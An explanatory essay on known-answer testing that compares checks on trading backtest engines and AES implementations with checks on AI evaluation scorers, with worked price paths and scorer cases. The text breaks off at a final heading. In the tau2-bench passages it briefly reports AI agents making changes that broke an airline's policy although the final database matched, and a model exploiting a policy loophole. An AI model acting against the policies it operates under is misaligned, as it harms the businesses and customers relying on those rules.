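# Known-answer tests for AI evaluation harnesses, and what carries over from checking trading backtests

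## What is being tested, and what a known answer is

To run a known-answer test on a program, a tester picks an input, works out the correct output without using the program, then runs the program on that input and compares the two outputs. Cryptographers have done this since the 1970s, and some people who check trading software do something similar with invented prices. It is less clear whether the practice also suits evaluation harnesses, the software that runs and scores tests of AI models. Harnesses have bugs, as all software does, and they produce many of the numbers people use to compare models.

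### One trading rule in a backtest engine

A backtest engine is software that computes what a trading rule would have earned on a given price history. *Correctness of Backtest Engines* (Löw, Maier-Paape and Platen, 2015) explains that the user writes the rule as a script, which the engine typically runs at the end of each period. The engine also tracks the orders and open positions, and works out which orders the market would have executed. The prices usually come as candles, which give the open, high, low and close price of each period, such as a day, but not the sequence of prices within it.

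Consider a trading rule simple enough to follow on paper: the trader owns ten shares after a day that closes higher than the day before, and none after a day that closes lower. Orders go in after the close and fill (execute) at the next day's opening price. Each order costs a $1 fee. The prices below are a constructed price path, an invented series chosen so that the correct trades and profit are known in advance.

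| Day | Open | Close | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Nothing, since there is no earlier day to compare with |
| 2 | 100 | 102 | The close is up, so a buy order goes in |
| 3 | 103 | 112 | The order fills at 103; the close is up again, so the shares stay |
| 4 | 111 | 109 | The close is down, so a sell order goes in |
| 5 | 107 | 107 | The order fills at 107 |

The prices give a signal, the signal triggers an order, the order fills, and the profit after fees is 10 × (107 − 103) − 2 × 1 = $38. If the engine reports anything else, either the engine or the hand calculation is wrong.

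The wrong figure often points to the fault. An engine that fills each order at the close that triggered it will buy at 102, sell at 109 and report $68. One that omits the fee on sales will report $39. The price path has to be chosen carefully, because if the shares had opened on days 3 and 5 at exactly the previous day's close, the first fault would not have changed the profit and the test would have passed.

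This rule uses only opening and closing prices. Rules with orders at fixed price levels are harder to check, because some candles allow more than one correct result.

### One question in an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is software that gives tasks to an AI model, collects its outputs, scores them, aggregates the scores and writes logs. One open-source example is *Inspect*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute built to test language models. An evaluation in Inspect has three main components. A dataset holds the questions, each with a target, which is either the correct answer or guidance for grading. A solver produces an output, in the simplest case by sending the question to the model. A scorer turns that output into a score.

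Inspect's documentation includes a small set of questions about who knows what. In one, Jackson and Chloe enter a hall, and the boots are in the bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The question is where the boots were at the beginning. The dataset stores the answer, "bathtub", and the stored answers make up the answer key. The harness sends the story and question to the model, which returns a sentence. A simple scorer could search that sentence for "bathtub" and return 1 if the word is there and 0 if it isn't. After scoring every question, the harness averages the scores and logs the details of each question.

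In a known-answer test, the tester replaces the model with a scripted model, which returns outputs fixed in advance. If two of its three outputs are right, the harness should report an average of 2/3. A test with one right and one wrong output would be worse, because a harness that scored right outputs as wrong and wrong outputs as right would still report the correct average of 1/2.

Many current evaluations use agents, which are models that call tools over many turns and change things as they go. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company that makes the Claude models, supplies the vocabulary. Each attempt at a task is a trial. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. An agent may finish by announcing a successful flight booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. (Anthropic's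 "grader" is the same thing as a scorer.)

The guide also shows how much a faulty evaluation can distort a result. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) that tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems, including a scorer that penalised "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". With those problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets the model act as an agent), the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't break down the 53-point increase, so it is unclear how much came from fixing the scorer.

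### Which parts correspond

| Backtest engine | Evaluation harness | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed price path | Scripted model output | Well for single questions, badly for agents |
| Fill logic | Scorer | Well where the answer is exact, badly elsewhere |
| Profit statement | Aggregate score | Well with a scripted model; with a real model the score is only an estimate |
| Trade ledger | Log | Well |
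| Nothing | Answer key | No counterpart |

The top row pairs prices with model output because both come from outside the program in normal use, and the tester has to fix them before anyone can work out a correct result. This is the oddest row, because a backtest uses prices to test a trading rule and an evaluation uses tasks to test a model, so one would expect prices to be paired with tasks.

Agent evaluations differ from simple backtests, where the price path stays the same whatever the rule buys or sells. An agent's next step depends on what its last tool call returned, so a script written in advance can stop matching the state of the environment.

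The answer key is a source of error that a backtest's fill logic doesn't have. Fill logic needs the orders, the prices and some conventions about how markets work. A scorer needs a list of answers that somebody typed in, and if that list is wrong, the scores will be wrong even when the scorer's logic is correct.

### Known answers in cryptography

Known-answer tests suit cryptography especially well. A cipher turns a message and a secret key into ciphertext, and its specification fixes every bit of the result. A standards body can therefore publish a few inputs with their correct outputs, and anyone who writes an implementation can check it against them.

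The test files of BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, contain such an example for AES, the US government's standard cipher. In hexadecimal notation it reads:

- Key: 000102030405060708090A0B0C0D0E0F
- Message: 00112233445566778899AABBCCDDEEFF
- Ciphertext: 69C4E0D86A7B0430D8CDB78070B4C55A

An implementation that gets one digit wrong has failed, and there is nothing to argue about.

*Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Gait, 1977) describes an early known-answer test for DES, the cipher that AES later replaced. Its 291 test cases were chosen to exercise every basic element of the algorithm, and an implementation that passed them all counted as verified. Gait added a Monte Carlo test, which runs the device on a long series of pseudorandom inputs, so a device built only to reproduce the 291 published answers would fail. Both methods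 are still in use, and the US standards agency NIST publishes examples of both for AES. The Monte Carlo test now runs for 10,000 iterations.

An implementation can pass known-answer tests and still contain bugs, because the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. NIST's *CAVP Testing* page provides examples for informal checks but states that they do not replace its formal testing programme. SHA-3 is a standard hash function, an algorithm that reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. It came out of a competition in which NIST gave entrants code for generating known-answer tests. Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) revisited that competition and still saw a need for four new tests, which they derived from properties that any secure hash function should have. Mouha (2023) later described a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in a SHA-3 implementation that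 affected Python and PHP, as an example of how such flaws can stay hidden for more than a decade.

### Where the correct answer comes from

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return true for leap years. It returns false for 1900, which is correct because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Anyone who knows this rule can serve as the oracle. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

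*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) describes simulators, compilers and search engines as standard cases of software whose correct output is hard to know. A backtest engine is also a simulator, and nobody knows what a trading rule should have earned on twenty years of real share prices without running one. A constructed price path avoids this difficulty because it is simple enough that the tester can work out the answer by arithmetic. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about synthetic time series in general, where the tester knows the answer beforehand, apart from any randomness in the series.

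The answer has to come from somewhere other than the program. If the tester runs the engine and saves the profit it reports as the expected value, the test will catch later changes to the code, but any fault already present will be part of the answer. Mughal and Bilal call such an oracle "implementation-derived". They argue that testers should ask what they would point to in defending any oracle's verdict. For the $38 above, that would be the written rules about fills and fees.

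Independence is easy to lose by accident. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by AI, and 12 of the project's defects were in the oracles. One test kept passing although the multiplication instruction it relied on was broken. It wrote values into an array and read them back using the same wrong formula for the position, so the errors cancelled.

People can also disagree about what the answer should be. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle, since one engineer's may differ from another's. The trading example has this problem in a mild form. $38 is correct only if orders fill at the next open, so the known answer depends on the specification being right.

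### Verification and validation

To verify a program is to check that it computes what its specification describes. To validate it is to check that this is the right thing to compute. Known-answer tests do the former. (The usage is not uniform: NIST's "validation" programme for ciphers checks conformance to a specification, which is verification in the sense used here.)

Löw and colleagues study whether a trading backtest engine works correctly, and treat overfitting as a separate problem. They warn that even a correct engine must be used carefully because of it. Traders often try many settings of a rule on the same price history and keep the most profitable one. That setting may have fit chance patterns in that history, and using it on future prices can lead to very large losses.

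Suppose 1,000 rules each guess by coin toss whether a share will rise or fall on each of 100 days. A typical rule will be right on 50 days, give or take 5. The best of the 1,000 will be right on about 66, which looks like skill. The engine counted every day correctly, but the winning rule still has only a 50% chance of being right the next day.

Evaluations of AI fail in both ways. Anthropic describes a verification failure at METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The instructions for some METR tasks were to reach a stated score, but the scorer passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. One known-answer test with an output exactly at the threshold would have exposed the mismatch.

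*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) discusses a case where such a test would not help. The benchmark tau2-bench puts agents in simulated customer service, and its scorer compares the final database with a stored correct version. Im points out that a scorer of this kind always returns a verdict, but that does not make the verdict valid. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), which found that in the benchmark's airline tasks, 8 to 17% of the agents' changes to the data broke the airline's policy even though the final database matched. The comparison code may have no bugs and still miss these violations, because it was not designed to check how the agent reached the final database.

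Some faults could be in either the code or the specification. When the CORE-Bench scorer rejected 96.12, the code was correct and the specification was poor if the specification required an exact match. If it allowed for rounding, the code had a bug. Writing a known-answer test for that output would at least have made somebody decide whether the scorer should accept it.

### Two reasons for doubt

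A cipher gives the same ciphertext every time, and a backtest of a fixed rule on fixed prices should give the same profit. But an AI model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, which is why evaluators run several trials. Nobody can write down the correct score in advance if the model's output is unpredictable. A scripted model, which returns preset outputs, solves this for much of the harness, but it replaces the AI model that the harness exists to measure. It also doesn't remove randomness elsewhere, such as in a scorer that is itself an AI model.

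The other doubt is that many AI tasks have no single exact answer, whereas AES allows only one ciphertext for each key and message. This would be true even if models were perfectly repeatable. A customer's question may have several good replies, and experts may disagree about whether a research summary is comprehensive. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in tau2-bench where Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the evaluation as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer. Two careful people could write down different expected scores for that output, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by arithmetic.

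## How backtest engines are checked against constructed prices

Neither doubt applies to a backtest engine that runs a fixed rule on fixed prices, except where a candle allows more than one correct result.

### A path of five bars

The price path below has five candles, which trading software often calls bars, and the rule is a little harder than the earlier one. If a bar closes more than 5% above the previous close, the trader buys one share at the next open. If a bar closes below the previous close, the trader sells the share at the next open. Each trade costs $1, and the trader never owns more than one share.

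| Bar | Open | Close | Change in close | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | | Nothing |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | +10% | A buy order goes in |
| 3 | 112 | 112 | +1.8% | The order fills at 112 |
| 4 | 112 | 105 | −6.3% | A sell order goes in |
| 5 | 104 | 104 | −1.0% | The order fills at 104 |

The trader pays 112, gets 104 back and pays two fees, so the correct result is a loss of $10.

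An engine can get the time of the fill wrong in two ways. It may fill an order at the close of the bar that triggered it (110 for the purchase, 105 for the sale), or at that bar's open (100 and 112). It may also charge one fee instead of two, or none at all. These are the results it would report:

| Where orders fill | Two fees | One fee | No fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next bar's open (correct) | −10 | −9 | −8 |
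| Signal bar's close | −7 | −6 | −5 |
| Signal bar's open | +10 | +11 | +12 |

All nine results differ, so a tester who sees −6 knows where to look first. The prices have to be chosen to make this work. Before fees, the three fill times earn −8, −5 and +12. These are at least $3 apart and fees are at most $2, so a fee mistake can't give the same result as a timing mistake. If filling at the close had earned −7 before fees, a result of −9 could have come from either kind of mistake.

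This path doesn't catch every fault, though. A program that ignores the 5% threshold and buys after any rise will also buy after bar 2 and report −10, just as a correct one does. Adding a bar at the start with an open and close of 97 exposes this fault, because bar 1 then closes 3.1% up. A correct program doesn't trade on that rise, but the faulty one buys at bar 2's open of 100, sells at 104 and reports a profit of $2.

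A rise of exactly 5% needs its own test because two reasonable ways to code the same rule can give different results. Most programs store fractions in binary, which can only approximate a number like 0.05. In the usual double-precision format, 105/100 − 1 comes out very slightly above 0.05, so a program that checks whether the result is greater than 0.05 will buy, while one that checks whether 105 is greater than 100 × 1.05 won't.

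### Look-ahead errors

The bottom row of the results shows the dangerous error, look-ahead, in which the backtest uses information the trader would not yet have had. The engine fills orders at the signal bar's open, so it buys before the rise that triggered the order. Here, that turns a $10 loss into a $10 profit. The same error inflates the results of almost any rule that buys after rises, because the backtest credits the rule with each rise that triggers a purchase.

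Filling at the signal bar's close is more debatable. A trader can't quite see the final close and also trade at it, but the price a moment later is often about the same, and some engines fill orders this way by design. ML4T, an open-source engine that can imitate several others, has presets that fill at the same bar's close to match VectorBT and LEAN, and at the next bar's open to match Backtrader and Zipline. With a $1 fee per trade, the five-bar path should therefore give −7 under the VectorBT preset and −10 under the Backtrader one. The backtesting.py documentation page *Module backtesting.backtesting* describes a switch between the two conventions. A result of −7 is therefore a bug only if the engine's specification says that orders fill at the next open.

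Time labels can also cause look-ahead. Some data sources label a bar with the time it opened and others with the time it closed. *Bar-Based Execution*, part of the manual for NautilusTrader, another open-source engine, requires users to make each bar available only at its closing time. Otherwise, if a one-minute bar is labeled 9:30 because it opened then, the engine treats it as complete at 9:30, and the trading rule can act on prices from the following minute. A constructed path won't reveal this error if the tester labels the bars correctly but the real data source doesn't, which is presumably why the manual includes an instruction to check a small sample of custom data before running a backtest.

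For five years, F-Squared Investments, an American investment manager, advertised results that contained a look-ahead error. Its AlphaSector strategy moved in and out of nine industry funds according to weekly trend signals. For most of the period the results covered, the signal depended on whether a fund's average price over the past 61 weeks (later 41) had risen since the week before. When F-Squared compiled AlphaSector's results for 2001 to 2008, it applied every signal one week too early. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out these facts in *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014), and the firm admitted them.

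The SEC calculated how much $100,000 invested in April 2001 would have grown by August 2008. It would have reached about $128,000 in the S&P 500 share index and $138,000 in AlphaSector with correctly timed signals, but F-Squared advertised $235,000. The SEC describes the advertised gain as about 350% larger than the correct one, but it was about 3.5 times as large, which is an increase of about 250%. Nearly all of the strategy's apparent advantage over the index came from the timing error.

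A simple constructed price path would have exposed the error. Suppose a fund's price stays at 100 for more than 61 weeks, jumps to 110 in one week and stays there. The average rises that week, so the rule buys at 110 and earns nothing. If the signals come a week early, the rule buys at 100 and earns 10%.

But a test would not have protected the investors, because F-Squared kept using the figures until September 2013, even after an employee found the error. The SEC found that the employee, who had made the calculation, noticed the mistake by late September 2008, shortly after the advertising began, and alerted the chief executive. The firm also described the figures as "not backtested", which was false regardless of how the signals were timed. The SEC (2014) announced that the firm would pay $35 million to settle.

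### Candles with more than one correct result

Many trading rules use orders that take effect only when the price reaches a set level. A stop buy takes effect when the price rises to its level, and a limit buy when the price falls to its level. A trader can attach a stop loss, which sells if the price falls to a lower level, and a target, which sells if it rises to a higher one.

Löw and colleagues use an example with a stop buy at 53 and a stop loss at 51, which becomes active only after the purchase. The next candle has an open of 52, a close of 53, a high of 53 and a low of 51. At least two price movements fit that candle:

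- The price goes from 52 up to 53, down to 51 and back up to 53. The trader buys at 53 and sells at 51, losing $2.
- The price goes from 52 down to 51 and then up to 53. The trader buys at 53 and still owns the share at the close, with no loss.

No amount of care in the code can tell these apart, because the candle is the same. Maier-Paape and Platen (2014), in *Backtest of Trading Systems on Candle Charts*, worked through the common order types to find where such undecidable cases arise. They complained that widely used trading platforms ignored the problem completely, and that many also made mistakes in cases with only one correct result. They recommend that an engine at least warn its users, and that it offer four modes:

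- Worst case takes the result that is worst for the trader, here the loss of $2.
- Best case takes the most favourable result, here the share bought at 53 and still held.
- Ignore drops the trade.
- Exact loads more detailed price data to find out what happened.

In the example, "best case" and "ignore" both show zero profit at the end of the candle, but the trader owns a share in only one of them. The expected result therefore has to include the position, because a test that checked only profit would miss an engine that mixed the two up.

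The true profit may fall outside the range between a backtest's worst-case and best-case results. Maier-Paape and Platen define best and worst for the current candle only, valuing an open trade at that candle's close, because looking further ahead would make the decision much more complex. In the example, the worst-case trader has already sold at a loss of $2, while the best-case trader still owns the share. If the next candle opens at 40, the stop loss sells that share at 40, for a loss of $13.

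A tester who wants to build undecidable candles on purpose can use the paper's results on which orders produce them:

| Orders | Can a candle be undecidable? |
|---|---|
| Limit buy with a stop loss | No |
| Limit buy with a target | Yes, if the price reaches the target in the candle where the purchase happens |
| Stop buy with a target | No |
| Stop buy with a stop loss | Yes |
| Share already owned, with a stop loss and a target | Yes, if both levels lie within the candle |

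The reason for this pattern is that a falling price has to pass a limit buy before it can reach the stop loss below it, so the purchase must come first. With a target above the limit buy, the sequence is uncertain, because the price might have touched the target before the trader owned anything. For stop buys, the directions are reversed. Maier-Paape and Platen also cover the stop limit buy, which becomes a limit buy only after the price has risen to a trigger level. It can be undecidable even with no other order attached.

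Several engines now handle these candles by assuming a path for the price. By default, NautilusTrader assumes that the price goes from the open to the high, then the low, then the close, which gives the loss of $2 in the example. An optional setting visits whichever extreme is nearer to the open first, which the manual describes as a heuristic. The example's open is exactly halfway between its high and low, and the manual doesn't specify how ties are handled, so a tester would want to try this case. The commercial platform MultiCharts also compares the distances from the open, according to *Intra-bar Price Movement Assumptions*. NinjaTrader, one of the platforms that Maier-Paape and Platen had listed, has a step that decides whether a bar first moved up or down, according to *Historical Order Backfill Logic*.

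Guessing the price movement within a candle makes the result repeatable, which is convenient for testing, but the guess isn't consistently cautious. Going to the high first is the worst case for a stop buy with a stop loss. It is the best case for a trader who already owns the share and has both a stop loss and a target inside the candle, because the target fills. The backtest therefore mixes optimistic and pessimistic decisions in proportions that depend on the orders, and the final profit doesn't show those proportions.

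More detailed data is the better remedy where it exists. In Trading Strategy's *EMA cross over strategy with stop loss*, the trading rule uses four-hour candles, while the engine uses one-hour candles to trigger stop losses. This should make undecidable cases rarer, though a one-hour candle can still contain two order levels.

### A finite test that covers every candle

A tester who picks candles by hand can't be sure there are enough of them. Löw and colleagues answer this question for the engine step that decides which waiting orders a candle fills. Their setup consists of the position held before the candle and a set of orders at levels *L*₁ < … < *L*ₘ. Given a setup, a candle and a mode (best case, worst case or ignore), the engine returns an entry price and an exit price, either of which can be "none". Its answer is correct if some continuous price movement would produce both that candle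 and those fills, and if the mode selects that answer. In ignore mode, an undecidable candle should give no entry and no exit.

Prices can take any value, so there are too many possible candles to test them all. But a waiting order depends only on whether the price has reached its level, and a fill can happen only at an order's level or at the candle's open. With orders at 51 and 53, a price has five possible positions: below 51, at 51, between 51 and 53, at 53, or above 53. Löw and colleagues use the values 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 to represent them.

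Four prices with five possible values each make 625 combinations, but in most of them the low is above the open or the high is below the close. To count the valid candles, suppose the high is *d* places above the low. There are 5 − *d* ways to position that pair and (*d* + 1)² ways to place the open and close at or between them. Summing from *d* = 0 to *d* = 4 gives 5 + 16 + 27 + 32 + 25 = 105 representative candles.

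Representative candles aren't quite enough. Suppose a candle lies entirely above 53, with an open of 54.2, a high of 54.9, a low of 54.1 and a close of 54.6. A stop buy at 53 should fill at the open, 54.2. The representative candle for this case has all four prices at 54, so an engine that wrongly fills at the close would still return 54 and pass. Löw and colleagues therefore allow four different values in each region between or beyond the order levels, which is enough because a candle has only four prices. One representative candle can become as many as 12 of these model candles. Two order levels give 264 model candles in total, and a computer can test them in all three modes almost instantly.

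The proof extends from 264 candles to all candles only if the engine is stable under transformations. A transformation *T* is any stretching or squeezing of the price scale that keeps prices in the same order. If the engine returns (entry, exit) for some candle and set of orders, it must return (*T*(entry), *T*(exit)) after *T* moves the candle and the orders. With *T*(*x*) = 2*x* + 1, for instance, orders at 51 and 53 move to 103 and 107, and the candle from the earlier example becomes open 105, close 107, high 107, low 103. If the engine originally bought at 53 and sold at 51, it must now buy at 107 and sell at 103.

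The theorem is that if a stable engine answers correctly on all the model candles of a setup at one fixed choice of levels, it answers correctly for that setup on any candle and at any levels.

The proof is easier to follow with numbers. Say the stop loss is at 980 and the stop buy at 1,010, and the candle has an open of 1,000, a close of 1,015, a high of 1,020 and a low of 990. Nobody tested this candle. Now choose a transformation that sends each price to a tested value:

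| | Stop loss | Low | Open | Stop buy | Close | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | 980 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 1,020 |
| After *T* | 51 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 53 | 54.0 | 54.1 |

Straight lines between these points define *T* everywhere else. The transformed candle is one of the model candles the engine was tested on and passed, so the engine buys at 53 and keeps the share. Because the engine is stable, undoing the stretching gives its answer for the original candle, which is to buy at 1,010 and keep the share. This answer must also be correct, because some price movement produces the model candle and its fills, and reversing *T* along that whole movement produces the original candle with the engine's fills. The same steps work for any other candle. Best and worst cases also carry over, because *T* never changes which of two prices is higher.

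This guarantee is much stronger than a few examples can give, but most of its strength comes from assuming that the engine is stable. An engine with a fault that affects only prices above 1,000 isn't stable, and it could pass all 264 tests. Running more candles can uncover such a fault but can't rule it out, though reading the code might. If the code that fills orders only compares prices with levels and returns a level or the open, it is stable apart from rounding. Löw and colleagues suggest test levels such as 51.05 to catch rounding errors in a market where prices move in steps of 0.01.

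Working out the correct answers for all the model candles by hand would be tedious, so Löw and colleagues generate them. They list price sequences that move one place at a time (52, 53, 52, 51 and so on) and run a reference engine on each sequence to get its fills. The reference engine receives every price in order, so it can always determine the fills. Each sequence also has a candle, so the list shows every result that a given candle allows. Sequences can be any length, but Löw and colleagues prove that if allowing one more price yields no new combination of candle and fills, longer sequences won't either. For the stop buy with a stop loss, sequences of up to 11 prices are enough.

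The reference engine could itself be wrong, but it has a simpler job than the engine under test, so it should be easier to check by hand.

### What the theorem assumes about markets

The theorem proves correctness under simplifying assumptions, some of which Löw and colleagues call "quite unreasonable" for real markets. They assume that the price moves continuously within a candle, so it never jumps over an order. They also assume that every order fills completely at the requested price and that the trader's own orders don't move the market. The setup allows at most one purchase and one sale per candle (or the equivalent for a trader betting on a fall). They expect much of the theory to extend to more trades per candle, but they leave this open and note that there might no longer be a single best or worst case.

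The theorem allows gaps between candles. NautilusTrader's *Fill Prices and Matching* gives the example of a stop order to sell at 100 that fills at 90 because the next bar opens there. This is consistent with the theorem, since a fill can happen at the open. If the bar opens before the trigger level and moves through it later, NautilusTrader fills the order at the trigger level, which amounts to the same no-gap assumption.

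Engines can also depart from these conventions deliberately. In *order fill price at different resolutions*, a thread on the trading platform QuantConnect's forum, John asked why a stop buy at 11 had filled at 12. The stock had closed at 10, and the next bar had a low of 10.5, a high of 14 and a close of 12. Derek Melchin replied that the platform's LEAN engine fills such orders at the higher of the stop price and the close plus slippage (an allowance for getting a worse price). With zero slippage, that rule is stable under transformations, but it would fail the model candles because a close of 12 may be neither the open nor an order level. To check LEAN, a tester would have to work out new expected answers from its rule.

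The larger limitation is that the theorem covers little of the engine. It leaves out running the trader's script, tracking orders and positions from one candle to the next, and fees. It also leaves out market orders, which fill at the next open, because Löw and colleagues consider them trivial to decide. The five-bar path contains only market orders, so an engine could pass every model candle and still report +10 on it. F-Squared's error was also about when to trade and didn't involve order levels. An engine therefore needs both kinds of test, because they cover different faults. The theorem also requires that fills depend only on which of a few numbers is larger, and it is far from obvious that a scorer reading free text has any comparable property.

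### What engine developers compare

The published test suites of open-source engines rely heavily on comparisons with other engines. For example, gobacktest (2026) is a rewrite of backtesting.py in Go. Its tests use the same price files that produced a stored set of backtesting.py results, and all 252 statistics match. The developer's instructions are never to change a price file without rerunning backtesting.py to update the stored results.

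That is a sensible test for a program meant to reproduce another, but all 252 statistics would still match if both programs made the same mistake with fees.

ML4T's developers take the comparison further. They report that it matches VectorBT and Backtrader in all 16 test scenarios each, and Zipline in all 15. They also ran it on 20 years of real prices for 250 assets, where it differed from Backtrader on one of roughly 217,000 trades and from VectorBT on 91 of roughly 210,000. Large runs like these can expose problems that a five-bar path would miss. But the agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be between independently written programs, because ML4T has more than 40 settings for imitating other engines. A developer who finds a mismatch can remove it by adjusting a setting, whichever engine was at fault.

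An example test in Backtrader's *Testing Guide* runs a strategy on two files of prices from early 2006 and confirms only that the engine returned one result. This would catch a crash but not a profit with the wrong sign. The guide also tells developers to verify that orders and positions are as expected.

NautilusTrader's developers use tests closer to the hand-worked kind. According to a comment in the source code of *nautilus-execution*, the part of the engine that handles orders, its tests check for exact numerical outputs. NautilusTrader's testing guide recommends property tests for rules that should hold across a whole class of inputs. These tests generate many inputs automatically and check the rule on each. The guide reserves hand-written tests for known quirks of particular exchanges and for bugs that have occurred before.

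One such property is that multiplying every price and the fee by ten should multiply the profit by ten. On the five-bar path, a correct engine's result would go from −10 to −100. An engine that fills at the signal bar's open would also pass, because its result would go from +10 to +100. The property test needs no hand calculation, but it misses this error because it doesn't check whether the result should be a loss, as the hand calculation does.

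## Testing the scorer with fixed outputs

The scorer is the easiest part of a harness to test by itself. Without running an AI model, a tester can type in an output, decide what score it deserves and check whether the code returns that score. The hard part is choosing which outputs to try, because a model can write almost anything.

### From a scoring rule to a list of outputs

A tester can build the list in four steps:

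1. Write the scoring rule in words, precisely enough for someone else to apply it.
2. Divide the possible outputs into classes that the rule should treat alike, such as bare numbers, numbers inside sentences, and text without numbers.
3. Choose one output from each class, and one on each side of any boundary where the score should change.
4. Write down the expected score for each output before running the code.

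The tester has to write down the expected scores before the run, because someone who has just seen the scorer accept "42.0" may decide that accepting it was the intended behavior.

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a scoring rule for two sets of maths problems clearly enough to test it. The scorer takes the first number inside the last `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that many models use to mark a final answer. If there is no box, it takes the last number in the final 160 characters. It compares this number with the first number in the answer key, so an output of 336 gets credit when the key is 336°.

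Classes for this rule include cases such as outputs with two boxes and outputs whose only number comes early. The 160-character limit is a boundary. Suppose the key is 42, and an output without a box gives the answer 142 followed by exactly 158 more characters, none of them digits. Code that cuts the text to its final 160 characters before looking for numbers will find "42" and score the wrong answer as right. The rule also depends on the keys being whole numbers. With fractions as keys, an output of 1/3 would get credit when the key is 1/2, because both start with 1.

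*SysTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that turn trading strategies into code, applies the same idea to constructed price paths. Each strategy has three to five paths of 50 bars, and each path should trigger one behaviour. One strategy buys when the price falls below a band around its recent average. On one path, the price drops below the band at bar 25 and recovers by bar 35, which should produce exactly one trade between those bars. On another, the price stays within the band, so there should be no trades. A third path tests the boundary at bar 20. Before that bar, the program has too little history to calculate the band and shouldn't trade.

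### Eight outputs for the answer 42

Suppose the key is 42, and the draft rule counts an output as correct if its final answer is the same as the key. We can score only half of the outputs below with that rule.

| Output | Expected score | Does the draft rule decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | Yes |
| `\boxed{42}` | 1 | Yes, because the box only marks the final answer |
| 24 | 0 | Yes |
| 142 | 0 | Yes |
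| 42.0 | 1 | No, because "the same" could mean the same number or the same characters |
| forty-two | 0 | No, because the rule doesn't cover numbers written as words |
| 42, not 24 | 1 | Not for a program, which needs a way to find the final answer |
| (empty) | 0 | No, because the model may not be to blame |

The last four expected scores are decisions, and another tester could reasonably make different ones. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people writing Inspect evaluations, recommends tidying outputs before comparing them, for example by trimming spaces. If an evaluation needs an exact match, its developers should document that. The advice to tidy outputs supports accepting 42.0 when the question asks for a count. If the question asks for a measurement to two significant figures, 42.0 is arguably wrong, because it has three.

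The tester has to check the prompt to decide how "forty-two" should be scored. If the prompt asked for digits, the model didn't follow an instruction and a score of 0 is fair. Otherwise, the model loses a point over a format the prompt didn't require.

An empty output is harder to score, because the model may have returned nothing or the harness may have lost the answer. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, part of Inspect's documentation, recommends that a scorer return a normal score for a wrong answer or a failure to follow the required format, and raise an error if something failed to run. A scorer can also leave an output unscored when it can't obtain a judgment, and the average then excludes that output. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and returns nothing for 10, it scores 60% if the blanks count as wrong and 67% if the average excludes them.

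In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how the software wrapped around a model changes its scores on safety benchmarks. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the output length limit, and counted multiple-choice responses that had text but no readable answer as incorrect.

### What two scorers do with them

UK AISI's page includes the code of two scorers that someone might use for this question. One searches for the key anywhere in the output, as in the bathtub example. The other takes the last number in the output and accepts it if it is within 1% of the key. Working through the code by hand gives these scores:

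| Output | Expected | Search for the key | Last number, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `\boxed{42}` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 142 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 42.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| forty-two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 42, not 24 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each scorer gets one output wrong. The text search accepts 142 because it contains "42", and the other scorer extracts 24 from "42, not 24".

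Taking the first number instead of the last would fix "42, not 24" but break "6 × 7 = 42". No rule based only on position handles both. It is better to tell the model in the prompt to put a marker such as "Answer:" before its answer, and to read only what follows the marker.

The tester has to decide what the scorer does when an output contains two answer markers. Gringras's scorer takes the last one, because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick often reasons at length before it settles on an answer. In one experiment on BBQ, a test of social bias, this raised the model's accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%, but it made little difference to the other models. Testing the scorer on a single fixed output with two different answers would have forced the tester to make this decision before the evaluation ran.

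For a key of 42, the 1% tolerance adds boundaries at 41.58 and 42.42. Both values are exactly 1% away from the key, but the code rejects them because of binary rounding, as in the example of a 5% price rise. This will rarely matter. The tolerance also grows with the key, which matters more. For a key of 42, the allowed error is 0.42, so the scorer rejects 41. For the documentation's sample question, 18 × 7, the key is 126 and the allowed error is 1.26, so the scorer accepts 125 and 127. For any key of 100 or more, it accepts a whole number that is off by one.

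A 1% tolerance is sensible for measurements, and the code only illustrates how to write a scorer. Still, people copy sample code, and a tester who tried near misses only with the key 42 wouldn't notice the problem. The tests should cover different kinds of keys as well as outputs.

### Scoring the answer key

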